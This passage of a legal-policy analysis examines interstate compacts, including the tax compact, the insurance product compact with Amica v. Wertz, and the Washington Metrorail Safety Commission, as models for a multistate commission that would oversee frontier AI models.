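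The court also looked at how members had behaved. Florida had deleted both the standard formula and the right to choose it, but the commission resolved in 1972 that Florida was still a member in good standing. By 2015, only seven of the 16 members used the standard formula. That July, the commission removed it from the model compact.

*Gillette Overturned* (2016), a note by the law firm Alston & Bird, points out that the two California courts applied the same test and reached opposite results. So the marks give drafters only a rough idea of what a court will decide. TEI (2016), an association of corporate tax professionals, complained in a brief to the US Supreme Court that the ruling let states unilaterally revoke their obligations under the compact.

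### Avoiding consent or being bound

The features that let the tax compact operate without congressional consent also helped show that it was not a contract. Powell had noted in its favour that each state was free to withdraw at any time, and the California court quoted the same words as evidence that members had not bound themselves. According to the Interstate Commission for Juveniles, if states keep the authority to alter an agreement unilaterally, it will generally not be a compact that they can enforce as a contract. The principle that no member may amend a compact alone therefore protects only agreements that a court treats as contracts.

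California changed its tax formula partly because other states had already moved away from equal weighting, and supporters of the change argued that keeping it put California-based companies at a disadvantage. A legislature could make the same argument against a strict AI evaluation standard once a neighbouring state had relaxed its own. A compact modelled on the tax compact would give the other members no good way to stop that legislature from weakening its standard.

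Such a compact would not protect developers either. In *Gillette*, the companies tried to enforce the compact because its formula would have lowered their taxes. AI developers might likewise support a compact in the hope that it would stop states from adding further requirements, and then find that any member could still add them.

Drafters could reduce the trade-off by letting states leave at any time but prohibiting them from changing the compact's terms in their own law while they remain members. The California court noted that the tax compact had no express prohibition of this kind. A court would be more likely to treat an AI compact that included one as a contract, and states would keep the right to leave, which the Supreme Court relied on in *U.S. Steel*.

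The gain would be modest, since a state that wanted weaker rules could leave. Requiring a year's notice before withdrawal would strengthen the promise, but the tax compact had no such requirement, so *U.S. Steel* does not show that a compact with one would be valid without Congress's consent. The California court also declined to decide whether a compact that is a binding contract but lacks that consent takes precedence over a state's other laws.

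### The Justice Department against California's carbon market

In October 2019, the federal government used the Compact Clause to challenge a state policy it opposed. California limits greenhouse gas emissions by issuing a fixed number of allowances, which companies can trade. Since 2014, the state had accepted allowances issued by Quebec, and the two governments had sold theirs in joint auctions that raised about $12 billion for California. The Justice Department argued that California's agreement with Quebec was both a treaty, which states may never make, and a compact made without Congress's consent.

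The agreement called for unanimous written consent to end it, and for each government to try to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *United States v. California* (2020) records how little these terms had constrained the governments. Ontario, which joined the market in January 2018, cancelled its programme that summer without giving notice. California had amended its own rules more than five times without consulting Quebec. A nonprofit company ran the auctions but could not make policy or enforce anything.

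The court ruled for California in March 2020. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. California*, the court found that the agreement had none of the four marks of a compact, one of which is an enforceable bar on a party changing or ending it alone. The court also found that the agreement did not increase California's power at the expense of federal supremacy. The federal government lost its remaining claim, about foreign affairs, that July and appealed in September.

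A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Still, the facts favoured the federal government, because the agreement was with a foreign government and the President had announced a conflicting climate policy. A loose agreement among US states on AI would be harder to challenge under the Compact Clause.

The ruling also shows that the marks of a compact are unsettled. This court took one of them to be a regional limitation, while California's high court had asked more broadly whether members owed each other reciprocal obligations. The broader reading makes more sense for AI, since the adult offender compact covers all 50 states and is no less a compact for it.

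### Treating silence as consent

Crocker, a law professor, argues that the Supreme Court has "essentially read the Compact Clause out of existence". The Court has never held that an agreement between states violated the clause. Scholars have found only one case in which any court found a violation, a 2015 Missouri trial court ruling about a group of states that developed school tests. An appeals court dismissed that case as moot. Crocker's criticism is close to White's. A compact that interfered with federal supremacy would be void on other grounds, so it is hard to think of one that would fail only for lack of Congress's consent.

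Crocker doubts that a better definition of "compact" would help, because states can cooperate in too many ways for any definition to separate harmless agreements from harmful ones. She proposes changing how Congress consents instead. Congress would create a "report-and-wait" system, in which states could submit an agreement and Congress's silence could count as consent. States would not have to take part but would have incentives to, and third parties might also be able to submit agreements. Courts could still review agreements under the Compact Clause.

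Such a system might have rescued the tax compact, whose supporters met with silence from Congress 12 times. It could help an AI compact even more, since consent can turn a compact into federal law. A divided Congress might then give an AI commission federal standing just by failing to act. Members who want to limit state AI rules would probably oppose the system for that reason. Congress would have to pass a law to set it up, so drafters cannot count on it.

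### Two kinds of AI commission

An AI commission that only recommended rules would almost certainly not need congressional consent. It could draft a standard for model evaluations, which each state could adopt, change or ignore. Member states would gain no new powers and could leave at any time, so the commission would have all three features that allowed the tax compact to operate without consent.

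An AI commission could test models as well as write recommendations. The tax commission's audits are a precedent for the shared evaluator that California, New York and Illinois lack. A state could ask the AI commission to test a model on its behalf, and other states could join the request and share the cost. If the developer refused to provide access or documents, the commission could go to court in any state that had adopted the audit article. To protect confidential material, the tax compact lets its commission disclose what it learns in an audit only as the requesting state's law allows.

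As an agent of the states, the commission can do for each state only what that state could do itself. It can audit a company's taxes because states already have that power. None of the three AI safety laws gives a state office a comparable power to test a model, so the states would first have to create one. Incident reporting would be easier, since all three states already require it and would mainly need to let their offices share the reports.

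If a commission could order a developer to keep a model off the market in every member state until the model passed an evaluation, states could not reject the commission's decisions. The compact would therefore lack one of the features Powell relied on in *U.S. Steel*. Whether it would need congressional consent depends on how a court reads that case.

A strict reading would require that any compact made without Congress's consent delegate no sovereign power, and this one would fail that requirement. On a looser reading, the features were only evidence on the main question, whether the states had gained power at federal expense. Powell wrote that courts should judge a commission's powers by that question too. An order to a developer exercises power over a company, and Congress could still override it by statute. The looser reading seems closer to Powell's reasoning, and no compact has yet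 lost in the Supreme Court under this clause. But the Court has not ruled on a commission that issues binding orders under a compact Congress has not approved. In *Dyer*, it upheld the Ohio River commission's power to issue orders, though Congress had approved that compact.

Courts would be more likely to hold states to a compact if its commission had real authority, because the lack of a joint regulatory body counted against the tax compact in *Gillette*. But such a commission would also attract lawsuits. The companies' case against the tax compact lasted from 1972 to 1978, and a developer ordered to withhold a valuable model would have good reason to fight as long. Several generations of models could be released and replaced in that time. States that want a commission to issue orders would therefore be wise to ask Congress for consent, even if they could probably do without it.

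A commission can also have powers that fall between making recommendations and issuing orders. Under the life insurance compact, a commission's standards apply in each member state unless that state opts out, though the Colorado Supreme Court limited the standards' effect in *Amica v. Wertz*.

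## The insurance compact: one commission approving companies' products

The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact is the closest existing model for approving a company's product in many states at once. It covers life insurance, annuities, disability income insurance and long-term care insurance. An insurer can submit a policy to the compact's commission and, if the commission approves it, sell it in nearly every state.

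Like the tax compact, this one began as a way to keep Congress from intervening. Insurers had to file each policy with every state where they wanted to sell it, while banks and securities firms offered competing products under federal rules. In the late 1990s, state regulators had to speed up their reviews or risk federal preemption, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement*, from the compact's commission, which calls itself the Insurance Compact. Colorado and Utah were the first states to enact the compact, in 2004.

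### Starting work with half the states

The compact took effect once two states had enacted it. Its commission could approve products only after either 26 states had joined or the members accounted for more than 40 percent of national premiums for the products covered, according to the compact text reproduced in the D.C. Council's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact Act of 2018* (2018). Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the commission met in June 2006 after reaching 26 states, and that Minnesota, the 27th, brought the members' share of premiums to 41 percent. The commission accepted its first filings a year later.

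The commission now has 48 members: 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. South Dakota was the most recent to join, in July 2024, according to the Insurance Compact's *2024 Annual Report*. California, New York, Florida and South Carolina are not members. A bill to bring New York in was in an Assembly committee in January 2026 (LegiList's *A 1732*). Florida's legislature passed a version of the compact but changed the text so much that the state did not become a member. The law firm Carlton Fields warned insurers that Florida would not recognise a policy approved only by the commission.

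The insurance compact works reasonably well without California and New York because insurers can file separately there. The 291 companies that registered with the commission in 2025 accounted for 85 percent of national premiums for these products, according to the Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report*. The two states' absence would matter more to an AI compact, because both have frontier safety laws and developers are concentrated in California.

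### Adopting a standard and opting out

Each member has one vote, which its chief insurance regulator normally casts. A uniform standard first needs the support of two thirds of a management committee of up to 14 members, then the votes of two thirds of the full membership, or 32 of the current 48. The six members with the most premium volume each have a seat on the committee, so large states get an early say without extra votes. The commission must also notify the insurance committees of every member's legislature before it adopts a standard. Once adopted, the standard takes effect after 90 days, or later if the commission so decides.

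A member state's legislature can opt out of a standard by passing a law, without giving a reason. The state's insurance regulator can also opt out by regulation, but must notify the commission within ten business days and make detailed findings that the standard would not reasonably protect the state's residents. The regulator has to start from a presumption that the standard would protect them reasonably. Until the opt-out takes effect, the standard applies in that state unless the commission agrees to suspend it. Oregon opted out of the standards for one type of annuity in 2025.

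Long-term care insurance has a broader exception. When a state joins, it can opt out of all present and future standards for that product, as the District of Columbia did. Arizona, which had opted out, passed a law in 2025 to opt in.

Long-term care insurance also led to the compact's only withdrawal so far. South Carolina had passed a law requiring its insurance director to rule on every increase in long-term care premiums. But in December 2021, the commission voted to keep a rule that let it approve increases below 15 percent itself, according to ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022). The state repealed the compact in May 2022. Hilton (2022), in *ACLI 'disappointed' by South Carolina decision to leave compact*, judged that this was not the start of a revolt. North Dakota and South Dakota have since joined.

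Policies that the commission approved before South Carolina left the compact remain approved there, according to the Insurance Compact's *Filer Announcement* (2022). The compact lets a departing state rescind such approvals only through the procedure in its own law for disapproving products. Under a similar AI compact, a state that left because it distrusted the commission's evaluations would have to keep accepting already approved models until it rejected them through its own process.

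### One policy, from filing to sale

Suppose an insurer wants to sell a ten-year term life policy in 30 member states. It must already hold a licence in each of them, because the commission approves products but leaves member states to license companies. The insurer pays an annual fee to register with the commission, then submits the policy through the electronic system that state regulators already use. It pays the commission's filing fee plus the fees the 30 states would have charged for separate filings.

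The commission's staff compare the policy with the uniform standard for that type of product. One requirement concerns the suicide exclusion, the period after purchase during which the insurer doesn't have to pay the full benefit if the policyholder dies by suicide. For years the standard capped this period at two years, so a reviewer could check compliance by reading the clause. Some products also need an actuary to review the insurer's calculations, which costs more.

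The commission can review products quickly. In 2026, it took an average of 11.5 business days to approve filings in its expedited programme, down from 15 in the previous two years (Insurance Compact, 2026). But the system is easily overloaded. In 2025, staff repeatedly closed the expedited queue because insurers were submitting complicated annuities with an average of 12 forms per filing. The office also lacked an actuary for a vacant post that year and had to bring in a consultant.

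If the commission rejects the policy, the insurer has 30 days to appeal to a review panel that the commission appoints. It can also go to court, but only where the commission has its main office. Disagreements during a review have been harder to settle. In early 2026, a commission committee was working on a way for insurers to challenge staff decisions without withdrawing the filing or submitting it to each state separately, and regulators said this would fill a long-recognised gap (Insurance Compact (2026)).

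Once the commission approves the policy, the insurer can sell it in all 30 states. The commission's standard then replaces each state's own rules on what the policy may contain. State regulators still regulate how the insurer treats its customers, but only the commission can decide, after a hearing, that the policy's wording violates the compact. The commission can also withdraw its approval, but only after notice and a hearing. Customers can still sue in state court, and attorneys general keep their powers.

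From June 2007 to the end of 2025, the commission approved about 15,770 products. It estimates that insurers would otherwise have needed roughly 559,630 separate state filings, or about 35 for each product. In 2025, it received 1,120 product filings and spent $3.6 million, or about $3,200 per filing. Its annual report lists 19 staff and consultants.

The members contribute nothing to this budget. The compact requires the commission to charge enough in filing fees to cover its costs, and in 2025 registrations and filings brought in almost $4 million. The commission also collected $3.1 million in state filing fees and passed it on to the members, so they did not lose revenue by letting the commission review products. That probably made it easier to persuade legislatures to join.

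Fees did not support the commission at first, however. Between 2007 and 2012 it borrowed from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' association. It did not make enough money to trigger repayment until 2019, and it is due to finish repaying in 2029. An AI commission would have far fewer companies to charge, so it would need large fees or a lender willing to wait years for repayment.

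### *Amica v. Wertz*

The cap on suicide exclusions led to the most serious legal challenge the compact has faced. In January 2014, Amica Life Insurance Company issued a $500,000 policy to Martin Fisher in Colorado, naming Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, just under 14 months later. The policy followed the commission's standard and excluded suicide for two years, but a Colorado statute prohibited insurers from using suicide as a defence after the first year.

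Amica refused to pay and asked a federal court to declare that it didn't have to. The federal court first asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's constitution allowed the compact at all, but the justices declined to answer. The federal court then ruled for Amica, concluding "to its surprise" that the legislature could let an agency modify a statute. Wertz appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court a narrower question, which it agreed to answer.

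In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled against the insurer. Like other state constitutions, Colorado's gives lawmaking power to the legislature, and the state's courts have long held that the legislature cannot hand that power to anyone else. The legislature can, however, pass a law that sets a definite framework and let an agency fill in the details. For example, the court had earlier allowed a state official to write conduct rules for bars under the liquor code. But an agency's rule cannot contradict a statute, so the court held that the legislature could not give the commission power to authorise a two-year exclusion when a statute allowed only one year.

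Amica and the regulators who supported it made several replies. The most relevant to other compacts was that Colorado had arguably never given up control, because its legislature could have opted out of the two-year rule. The court doubted that the opt-out was effective, since a standard could take effect while the legislature was not in session. More fundamentally, it held that a chance to reject a rule later does not cure an improper delegation. An opt-out applies only from then on, by which time the improper rule would already have been in force.

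The NAIC (2018) had argued that the commission merely offered insurers an alternative path, and that the one-year rule still governed policies filed with Colorado itself. The court replied that the statute covered "any" life insurance policy from a company doing business in the state. The court also found it irrelevant that Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and may have voted for the standard, because only the legislature could override its own law.

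The legislature had voted in 2004 to give the commission's standards the force of law, so the ruling seems a little hard on it. But that vote approved a procedure, and the legislature was never asked whether insurers should get a second year. The ruling also applies only when a compact lacks congressional approval and its commission adopts a rule that conflicts with a Colorado statute. Where no statute conflicts, the commission's standards remain valid in Colorado.

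### Why the Ohio River commission survived

The insurer relied partly on *Dyer*, the 1951 case in which the Ohio River commission survived a similar challenge. West Virginia's highest court had ruled for the state's auditor, Edgar Sims, who refused to pay the $12,250 that the legislature had set aside for the commission.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for the Court that a state cannot be the final judge of its obligations to another state, even when the dispute depends on the state's own constitution. He also found nothing in West Virginia's constitution to prevent the state from solving a shared problem through a "reasonable and carefully limited delegation of power".

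The delegation was limited. The compact itself required the removal of at least 45 percent of suspended solids from sewage discharged into shared rivers. The commission could demand more in specific cases, but only after an investigation and a hearing. No order against a company or city took effect unless most of the commissioners from its own state agreed, so West Virginia's three commissioners could block any order against a West Virginia factory. By contrast, the insurance commission's standards can take effect in a state whose representative voted against them.

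The Colorado court distinguished *Dyer* on a different ground. Congress had consented to the Ohio River compact in 1940 but had never approved the insurance compact. The court accepted that rules made under a compact can override state law, but said the cases allowing this rested on the supremacy of federal law. All the cases Amica cited involved compacts that Congress had consented to.

*Dyer* does not obviously depend on consent. Frankfurter's point about a state judging its own obligations seems to apply to any binding compact, while Justice Stanley Reed, who agreed with the result, rested it on federal supremacy. Some authority also goes against the Colorado court on the broader question. The Insurance Compact's *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022) cites a survey by Jeffrey Litwak and John Mayer, who point to decisions from 1989 and 1991 as examples of courts letting compacts without consent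 override conflicting state law.

However, *Dyer* did not involve a commission that had overridden a state statute, and Frankfurter expressly left open what would happen if a state's constitution prohibited delegation to an interstate agency, so the two decisions are compatible. An AI compact would be safest with both consent and a limited delegation.

### The commission claims consent, then changes its rule

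The Colorado ruling worried the commission. Squire Patton Boggs (2021), the law firm that reviewed its governance, found that a minority of other member states had constitutional provisions similar to Colorado's; the next lawsuit might come from any of these states.

The commission first responded by arguing that Congress had consented after all. In October 2006, Congress passed a law authorising the District of Columbia to join an interstate compact on insurance products and to delegate the necessary powers to a joint commission. The commission now says this law implied consent to the whole compact, which would make its standards federal law. It formally adopted this view in 2022, according to the Insurance Compact (2023). Nobody had seriously argued for consent in *Wertz*, where the commission took part as a friend of the court but had not yet developed a position on the question.

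The argument that Congress consented to the compact through the 2006 law is respectable but far from certain. The title of the relevant section names the compact, and the commission points out that in *Cuyler v. Adams* the Supreme Court treated a law bringing the District of Columbia into the detainer agreement as reaffirming consent. But in that case Congress had already approved such agreements in advance. The 2006 law would have to create consent for dozens of states by giving permission to the District alone, which did not join until 2019.

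Another difficulty is that the compact makes a provision ineffective in any member state where it exceeds the constitutional limits on the legislature. Congressional consent would turn this clause into federal law along with the rest of the compact, so Colorado could argue that federal law requires the commission to yield. The commission replies that reading the clause so broadly would defeat the compact's purpose, and that the clause still protects companies from arbitrary decisions.

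Although the commission had claimed that its standards prevail over state law, in December 2022 it amended its life insurance standards so that the disputed exclusion may last two years "or any shorter period" that state law requires. New products had to comply from April 2023 and products already on sale from that October, according to the Insurance Compact's *FIN 2023-1* (2023).

Insurers' trade groups had objected that exceptions for particular states would threaten uniformity, raise costs and perhaps lead companies to use the commission less, according to the Insurance Compact's *Recommendation of Draft Amendments to Address Colorado Statutory Conflict* (2022). The commission's governance committee kept the exception narrow. It left out a second proposed change, for a Colorado law on gender-neutral premiums in long-term care insurance, and deferred other conflicts until the commission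 had a better process for them.

No other court appears to have followed *Wertz*, but this is only weak evidence that other states would reject its reasoning, because courts had few opportunities to extend the decision. Amica and Wertz settled before the federal appeals court could rule, and the amendment removed the most obvious reason for a second suit. CLAROLA's *Developments in Interstate Compact Law and Practice 2022*, a survey of the field, found "no blockbuster judicial decisions" on compacts that year.

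### What carries over to AI

The insurance compact's supermajority vote, early role for the largest states, approvals that hold in every member state, and funding from companies would all suit an AI compact. The insurance commission can also let insurers certify some products themselves, and a similar power might be useful to an AI commission for minor updates to models it had already tested.

Some of the reasons for uniform insurance rules also apply to AI. The commission explains that people keep these policies when they move, and that the risks of death and illness do not vary by state. A frontier model has much the same capabilities in Ohio as in Texas.

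Insurers, however, had a strong reason to want the compact that AI developers do not yet have. They already needed approval from each state, and the commission replaced about 35 filings with one. Insurers can still file state by state, so the commission has to attract their business. No state currently requires approval of a frontier model, so most developers would have little reason to submit one to an AI commission if submission were voluntary. An AI compact would have to make approval compulsory, or its members would first have to require approval under their own laws.

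Developers might accept a compact for a different reason, to replace several states' conflicting requirements with one set. *Wertz* shows that this could be difficult without Congress's consent. If an AI commission gave developers five days to report a critical safety incident while New York's statute still required a report within 72 hours, a developer that reported on the fourth day would satisfy the commission but break New York law. If New York's courts followed Colorado's, the state could still fine the developer.

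Drafters could treat the commission's standards as minimums and leave stricter state laws in force. This would avoid most conflicts of that kind, but developers would lose the single rule that might have persuaded them to support the compact. Drafters could also write the main duties into the compact, so that each legislature votes on them, and leave only the technical details to the commission. That would fit Colorado's distinction between making law and filling in details, and resembles the Ohio River compact's 45 percent rule.

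The case for doing without Congress's consent is also weaker for AI than it was for insurance, because no federal law leaves the regulation of AI largely to the states. The insurance compact's drafters thought they did not need consent because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 had left the regulation of insurance largely to the states.

The biggest difference is in the standards. Life insurers have extensive records of how long people live, actuaries have agreed methods for setting premiums from them, and many of the other requirements are about policy wording. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a model that passes a test for dangerous behaviour may still behave dangerously in use. Two competent evaluators could reach different conclusions about the same model. A commission could still require developers to run specified tests and disclose the results, but a decision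 to reject a model would be harder to defend, especially in court.

AI standards would also need to change more often. The commission held its first public hearing on the suicide exclusion in August 2021, and the change took effect for new products almost 20 months later. It has since created a faster process for rules that nobody opposes, but that would not help much with AI evaluations, because someone would almost certainly oppose a change that blocked a valuable model.

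Finally, insurance reviewers mostly read documents, whereas an AI commission would need access to the model itself. It might also have to act quickly if an approved model turned out to be dangerous. The insurance commission can subpoena evidence, but the compact's list of its powers does not include fining an insurer, and it must hold a hearing before it withdraws an approval. That delay is tolerable for a badly worded policy, but a better precedent for dangerous models is the commission that inspects Washington's Metrorail system and can order trains out of service.

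## The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission: inspections and orders to stop

The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC) has several powers that an AI commission would need in an emergency. It can enter the transit operator's premises, demand its data and order dangerous equipment out of use. Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia created the WMSC by compact to oversee Metrorail, the capital region's 98-station rail system. The operator, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA, usually called Metro), is also a compact agency of the same three jurisdictions.

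### The committee that came before

Before the commission existed, the three jurisdictions' transport departments ran a Tri-State Oversight Committee under a memorandum of understanding. According to WMSC's *Staff* web page, the committee lacked the enforcement powers that the commission now has. The page also shows that the commission's acting chief executive once chaired the committee.

In 2009, a collision between two trains near Fort Totten station killed nine people. In January 2015, electrical arcing near L'Enfant Plaza station caused a smoke accident that killed one passenger and injured 91 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, blamed both accidents partly on the committee's inadequate oversight. It restated that finding in *Derailment of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train Near Rosslyn Station*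 (2023).

California, New York and Illinois could set up a similar committee on AI fairly quickly, and it could help their offices compare incident reports. But if the committee found that a model was dangerous, it would have to persuade the developer or one of the three states to act.

### Federal pressure on the states

A 2012 federal law required states with rail transit to have safety oversight agencies that were legally and financially independent. After the L'Enfant Plaza accident, the NTSB wanted to go further and put Metro under the Federal Railroad Administration, which generally oversees overland railways. WTOP's *Federal agency’s safety oversight recommended for Metro* (2015) explains that Congress would first have had to reclassify Metro as a commuter railway. The Transportation Secretary instead had the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) temporarily take over safety oversight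 from the committee.

On 8 February 2016, the FTA gave the three jurisdictions a year to set up a new oversight body and get it certified. They missed the deadline, and the FTA began withholding 5 percent of their funding from one federal transit programme. The amount was $8.9 million at first and would have reached $15 million by the end of the fiscal year, according to a letter from Virginia members of Congress in the Congressional Record's *Granting Consent and Approval of Congress to Establish Washington Metrorail Safety Commission* (2017). All three jurisdictions had enacted the compact by March 2017. Congress approved it that August in *Public Law 115–54* (2017), and the FTA certified the commission in March 2019.

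Thirteen months is very fast for a compact; even the tax compact took 19. The notice a year before the penalty probably contributed more to this speed than the penalty itself, because all three jurisdictions were already moving bills when the FTA began withholding money. The penalty also hurt transit systems that had nothing to do with Metro. Representative Gerry Connolly of Virginia called the decision "crude and punitive" and pointed out that the FTA had not published its certification materials until four days after it announced the penalty.

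Congress could use the same method for AI by making some federal grants depend on states having a qualified oversight body. States that wanted to share the cost of evaluators would then have a good reason to form a compact. But federal officials would decide which bodies qualified.

### Powers in the compact text

The compact makes Metro subject to the commission's rules and orders. The commission can:

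- enter the rail system to inspect and test its equipment, staff and operations, and enter neighbouring land after reasonable notice;
- examine Metro's electronic records and databases, using subpoenas if necessary;
- investigate hazards, incidents and accidents;
- audit Metro's compliance with its own safety plan over each three-year period;
- require corrective action plans from Metro, then approve and enforce them;
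- issue fines, and direct Metro to put safety-critical items first in its spending;
- direct Metro to suspend people from safety-sensitive jobs;
- remove a specific vehicle, piece of infrastructure or hazard from the system;
- restrict, suspend or prohibit service on all or part of the system.

Each jurisdiction appoints two of the six voting members, who may not hold elected office or work for Metro. Most decisions need four votes, so any two jurisdictions can outvote the third. An order to restrict or suspend service needs a unanimous vote of the members present and voting.

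Metro can ask the commission to reconsider an order and can then challenge it in one of three named federal courts. The order stays in force during these challenges unless the commission or the court suspends it. This is the biggest difference from the insurance commission, which must hold a hearing before it withdraws an approval. The Metro rule is better for a dangerous AI model, though a developer would bear the losses from a mistaken order. The compact generally protects the commission from paying damages for its regulatory decisions.

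Two less prominent clauses would also be useful in an AI compact. One makes inconsistent laws inapplicable to the commission and its activities. Congress approved this compact, so the clause has the federal backing that the insurance compact lacked in *Amica v. Wertz*. The other has the commission follow federal freedom-of-information rules instead of its members' own. With a single disclosure rule, an AI commission could give confidential incident reports the same protection whichever state forwarded them.

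Third, the commission sets its own staffing level and pay, and the employment laws of its member jurisdictions do not bind it. Its safety staff must be qualified, which includes completing a federal training programme. An AI commission with similar freedom could offer evaluators more than a state pay scale allows, if its member states were willing to fund the salaries.

The commission's money comes from federal grants and equal contributions from the three jurisdictions, which must agree unanimously on the amount. Its budget was $4.5 million at the start, according to The Washington Times (2018), and $7.53 million in the 2026 fiscal year, according to its annual report (WMSC, 2026). The 2026 budget, which covers the oversight of one railway, is more than twice what the insurance commission spent in 2025 to review over a thousand products.

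### The wheels that moved

On 12 October 2021, a Blue Line train carrying 187 passengers derailed in a tunnel in Arlington, Virginia. One passenger was taken to hospital and soon released. The train had already come off the rails and slipped back on twice that afternoon, over an hour and 20 minutes, according to WUSA9.

The train was from Metro's newest series, the 7000. On these cars, a press forces each wheel onto an axle slightly wider than the hole in the wheel, and the tight fit is supposed to keep the wheel in place. The NTSB found that the wheels on one axle had moved outward until the distance between them was 2 inches over the limit, and one of them left the rail where the track divided. The car had passed a measurement of this distance in July and a visual inspection that morning.

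Metro had known about the problem for more than four years. In 2017, its inspectors found four 7000-series axles with wheels too far apart. They found one in 2018, four in each of the next two years, and 18 in 2021 before the derailment. The manufacturer, Kawasaki, replaced the faulty parts under warranty. Metro's railcar department never analysed the trend, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone at Metro outside that department knew of the problem. Metro first told the commission about the problem after the derailment, according to minutes from WMSC (2021).

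The commission could have demanded those inspection results at any time, but it had no particular reason to ask. In December 2020 it had approved a safety plan that required Metro's departments to share failure trends with one another. After the derailment, the NTSB recommended that the commission set up a programme to monitor how Metro analyses trends.

An AI commission could easily have the same blind spot. The state AI laws mostly require developers to report incidents only after they cause harm, and Metro's wheels had apparently harmed nobody until the derailment. An AI company would probably not have to report a comparable series of small failures. To catch such a pattern early, a commission would need regular access to the developer's records of minor failures and near misses, as well as its incident reports.

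### Sixty percent of the fleet

Five days after the derailment, the commission ordered Metro to take every 7000-series car out of passenger service by 5 a.m. the next day. The main reason, according to WMSC's *Order Removing 7000 Series Railcars From Revenue Service* (2021), was that nobody knew how common the defect was or how often Metro would have to inspect the cars to catch it in time. The order also required Metro to find the defect's cause, develop a way to detect and prevent it, and carry out a plan for safely returning each car to service.

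The 748 cars made up about 60 percent of the fleet, and Metro expected to run only about 40 trains that Monday (The Hill's *DC’s Metro pulls half of its rail cars over safety compliance problem*). The chair of Metro's board called the decision "a necessary safety precaution" (DCist's *Metrorail Safety Commission Orders WMATA to Pull 7000 Series Trains*).

Only the commission's chief executive signed the order. It probably relied on the power to remove specific vehicles, which designated employees can use, rather than the power to suspend service, which requires a unanimous vote. Removing that many vehicles still cut service drastically. Drafters of an AI compact would similarly have to decide who may withdraw a single model, since one model may bring in most of the revenue for some developers.

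Later inspections supported the commission's caution. By November 2022, Metro had checked all 2,992 axles in the series and found about 50 more with wheels at or beyond the limit, though none as far out as the one that derailed. Those were under 2 percent of the total, but an eight-car train has 32 axles, so if the faulty ones had been spread at random, roughly four in ten trains would have had at least one.

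A narrower order might have been possible. Metro had tightened the specification for the wheels' fit in 2017, and 255 of the 748 cars had entered service with the tighter fit. A consultant's study published in 2023 found that tighter wheels moved less often, but in October 2021 even the railcar department did not know what was causing the movement.

### Returning the cars to service

Metro wrote the plans for bringing the cars back, and the commission reviewed them. On 14 December 2021, the commission announced that it had "no technical objections" to the first plan, under which Metro would gradually return up to 336 cars and inspect each one every seven days. Metro would then wait 90 days before releasing any more, according to Luczak's *WMATA 7000-Series Cars Sidelined, Again*.

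The plan lasted about two weeks. The commission found that five of the first 40 cars back in service did not meet the plan's inspection criteria, Trains reports, and on 29 December it issued a second order. WMSC's *Order Keeping 7000 Series Trains Out of Service* (2021) took all the cars out of service again. This time Metro needed internal checks on its own compliance, an inspection schedule based on data, and the commission's approval of a revised plan. Metro still moved some of the cars, without passengers, on its main lines at least twice, in breach of its own safety requirements, according to WMSC minutes (2022).

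Cars began to return in June 2022. That autumn, Metro wanted many more of them to open its Silver Line extension to Dulles airport, and the dispute became public. On 17 October, exactly a year after the first order, the commission rejected Metro's latest plan. In its letter, it said the available safety information didn't support the plan and accused Metro's senior leaders of making "incorrect statements" to justify looser standards, The Washington Times reports. Two days later, Metro announced that the extension was ready but that it didn't have enough trains to run it.

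Virginia's two senators told the agencies to end their "turf battles" and met with both. Within days, the agencies reached an agreement that gave Metro unlimited use of about 420 of the cars, more than double the previous number, with regular inspections (Trains). According to METRO Magazine, the commission said the safeguards in the new plan reflected the data then available. That may be true, but the timing suggests that political pressure also helped.

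The permanent repair took much longer. Metro rebuilt the axles on all 748 cars with a tighter fit. In June 2026 it asked the commission to close the December 2021 order. The commission closed that order and the October 2021 one on 7 August, nearly five years after the derailment (WMSC, *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders*, 2026). Metro must keep the new inspection and maintenance measures in place.

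### Complaints about cost and overreach

Riders bore much of the burden through longer waits and crowded trains. A WUSA9 headline put the cost of replacing the wheels at $55 million over several years. *A report card for Randy Clarke, Metro's General Manager*, published by Greater Greater Washington, a group that campaigns for better transit, sided with Metro on the trains' return, which it called "painfully slow".

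The commission replied that Metro had caused the delay. It said in Axios' *Metro is in a Silver Line standoff with the safety commission* (2022) that it was still concerned about the axles and that Metro had chosen not to use approaches supported by the data. The commission has the better case for the first year, because Metro broke its own return plan almost immediately. It is harder to judge whether the commission could safely have accepted more cars in autumn 2022.

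By January 2023, Metro had also successfully appealed a directive to pull about 50 train operators from service over gaps in their training, according to Mass Transit. Appeals can evidently correct the commission's decisions, though filing one does not automatically suspend an order.

Metro's most direct charge of overreach came in a dispute over records. In February 2024, the commission began an audit of how Metro checks that its workers are fit for duty. Metro had cooperated with all 21 earlier audits but refused most of the document requests for this one, according to WMSC's *Audit of Fitness for Duty and Occupational Health Programs* (2025). The commission issued a subpoena that April and sued in October. Metro called some demands "unreasonable" and said the commission had exceeded its authority (*WMATA Sued by Safety Commission in Dispute Over Worker Safety*). The commission argued that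 the compact and federal rules require such audits. A federal magistrate judge ruled for the commission in December 2025, 20 months after the subpoena, and Metro filed objections.

The commission could stop more than half of Metro's fleet overnight but could not get a set of documents in 20 months. An AI developer that refused to hand over test results could delay an evaluation for just as long, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. Drafters could avoid much of this delay by making access to records a condition of release, because a developer that withheld them would then delay its own product.

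### Approval before equipment goes live

The commission already does something similar for new equipment. It selects some of Metro's projects for in-depth review, and Metro cannot put those into passenger service until the commission concurs. By concurring, the commission confirms that Metro has followed its own safety certification plan and kept its other written safety commitments. This resembles the state AI laws, which hold developers to frameworks they write themselves, except that the commission can refuse permission to start.

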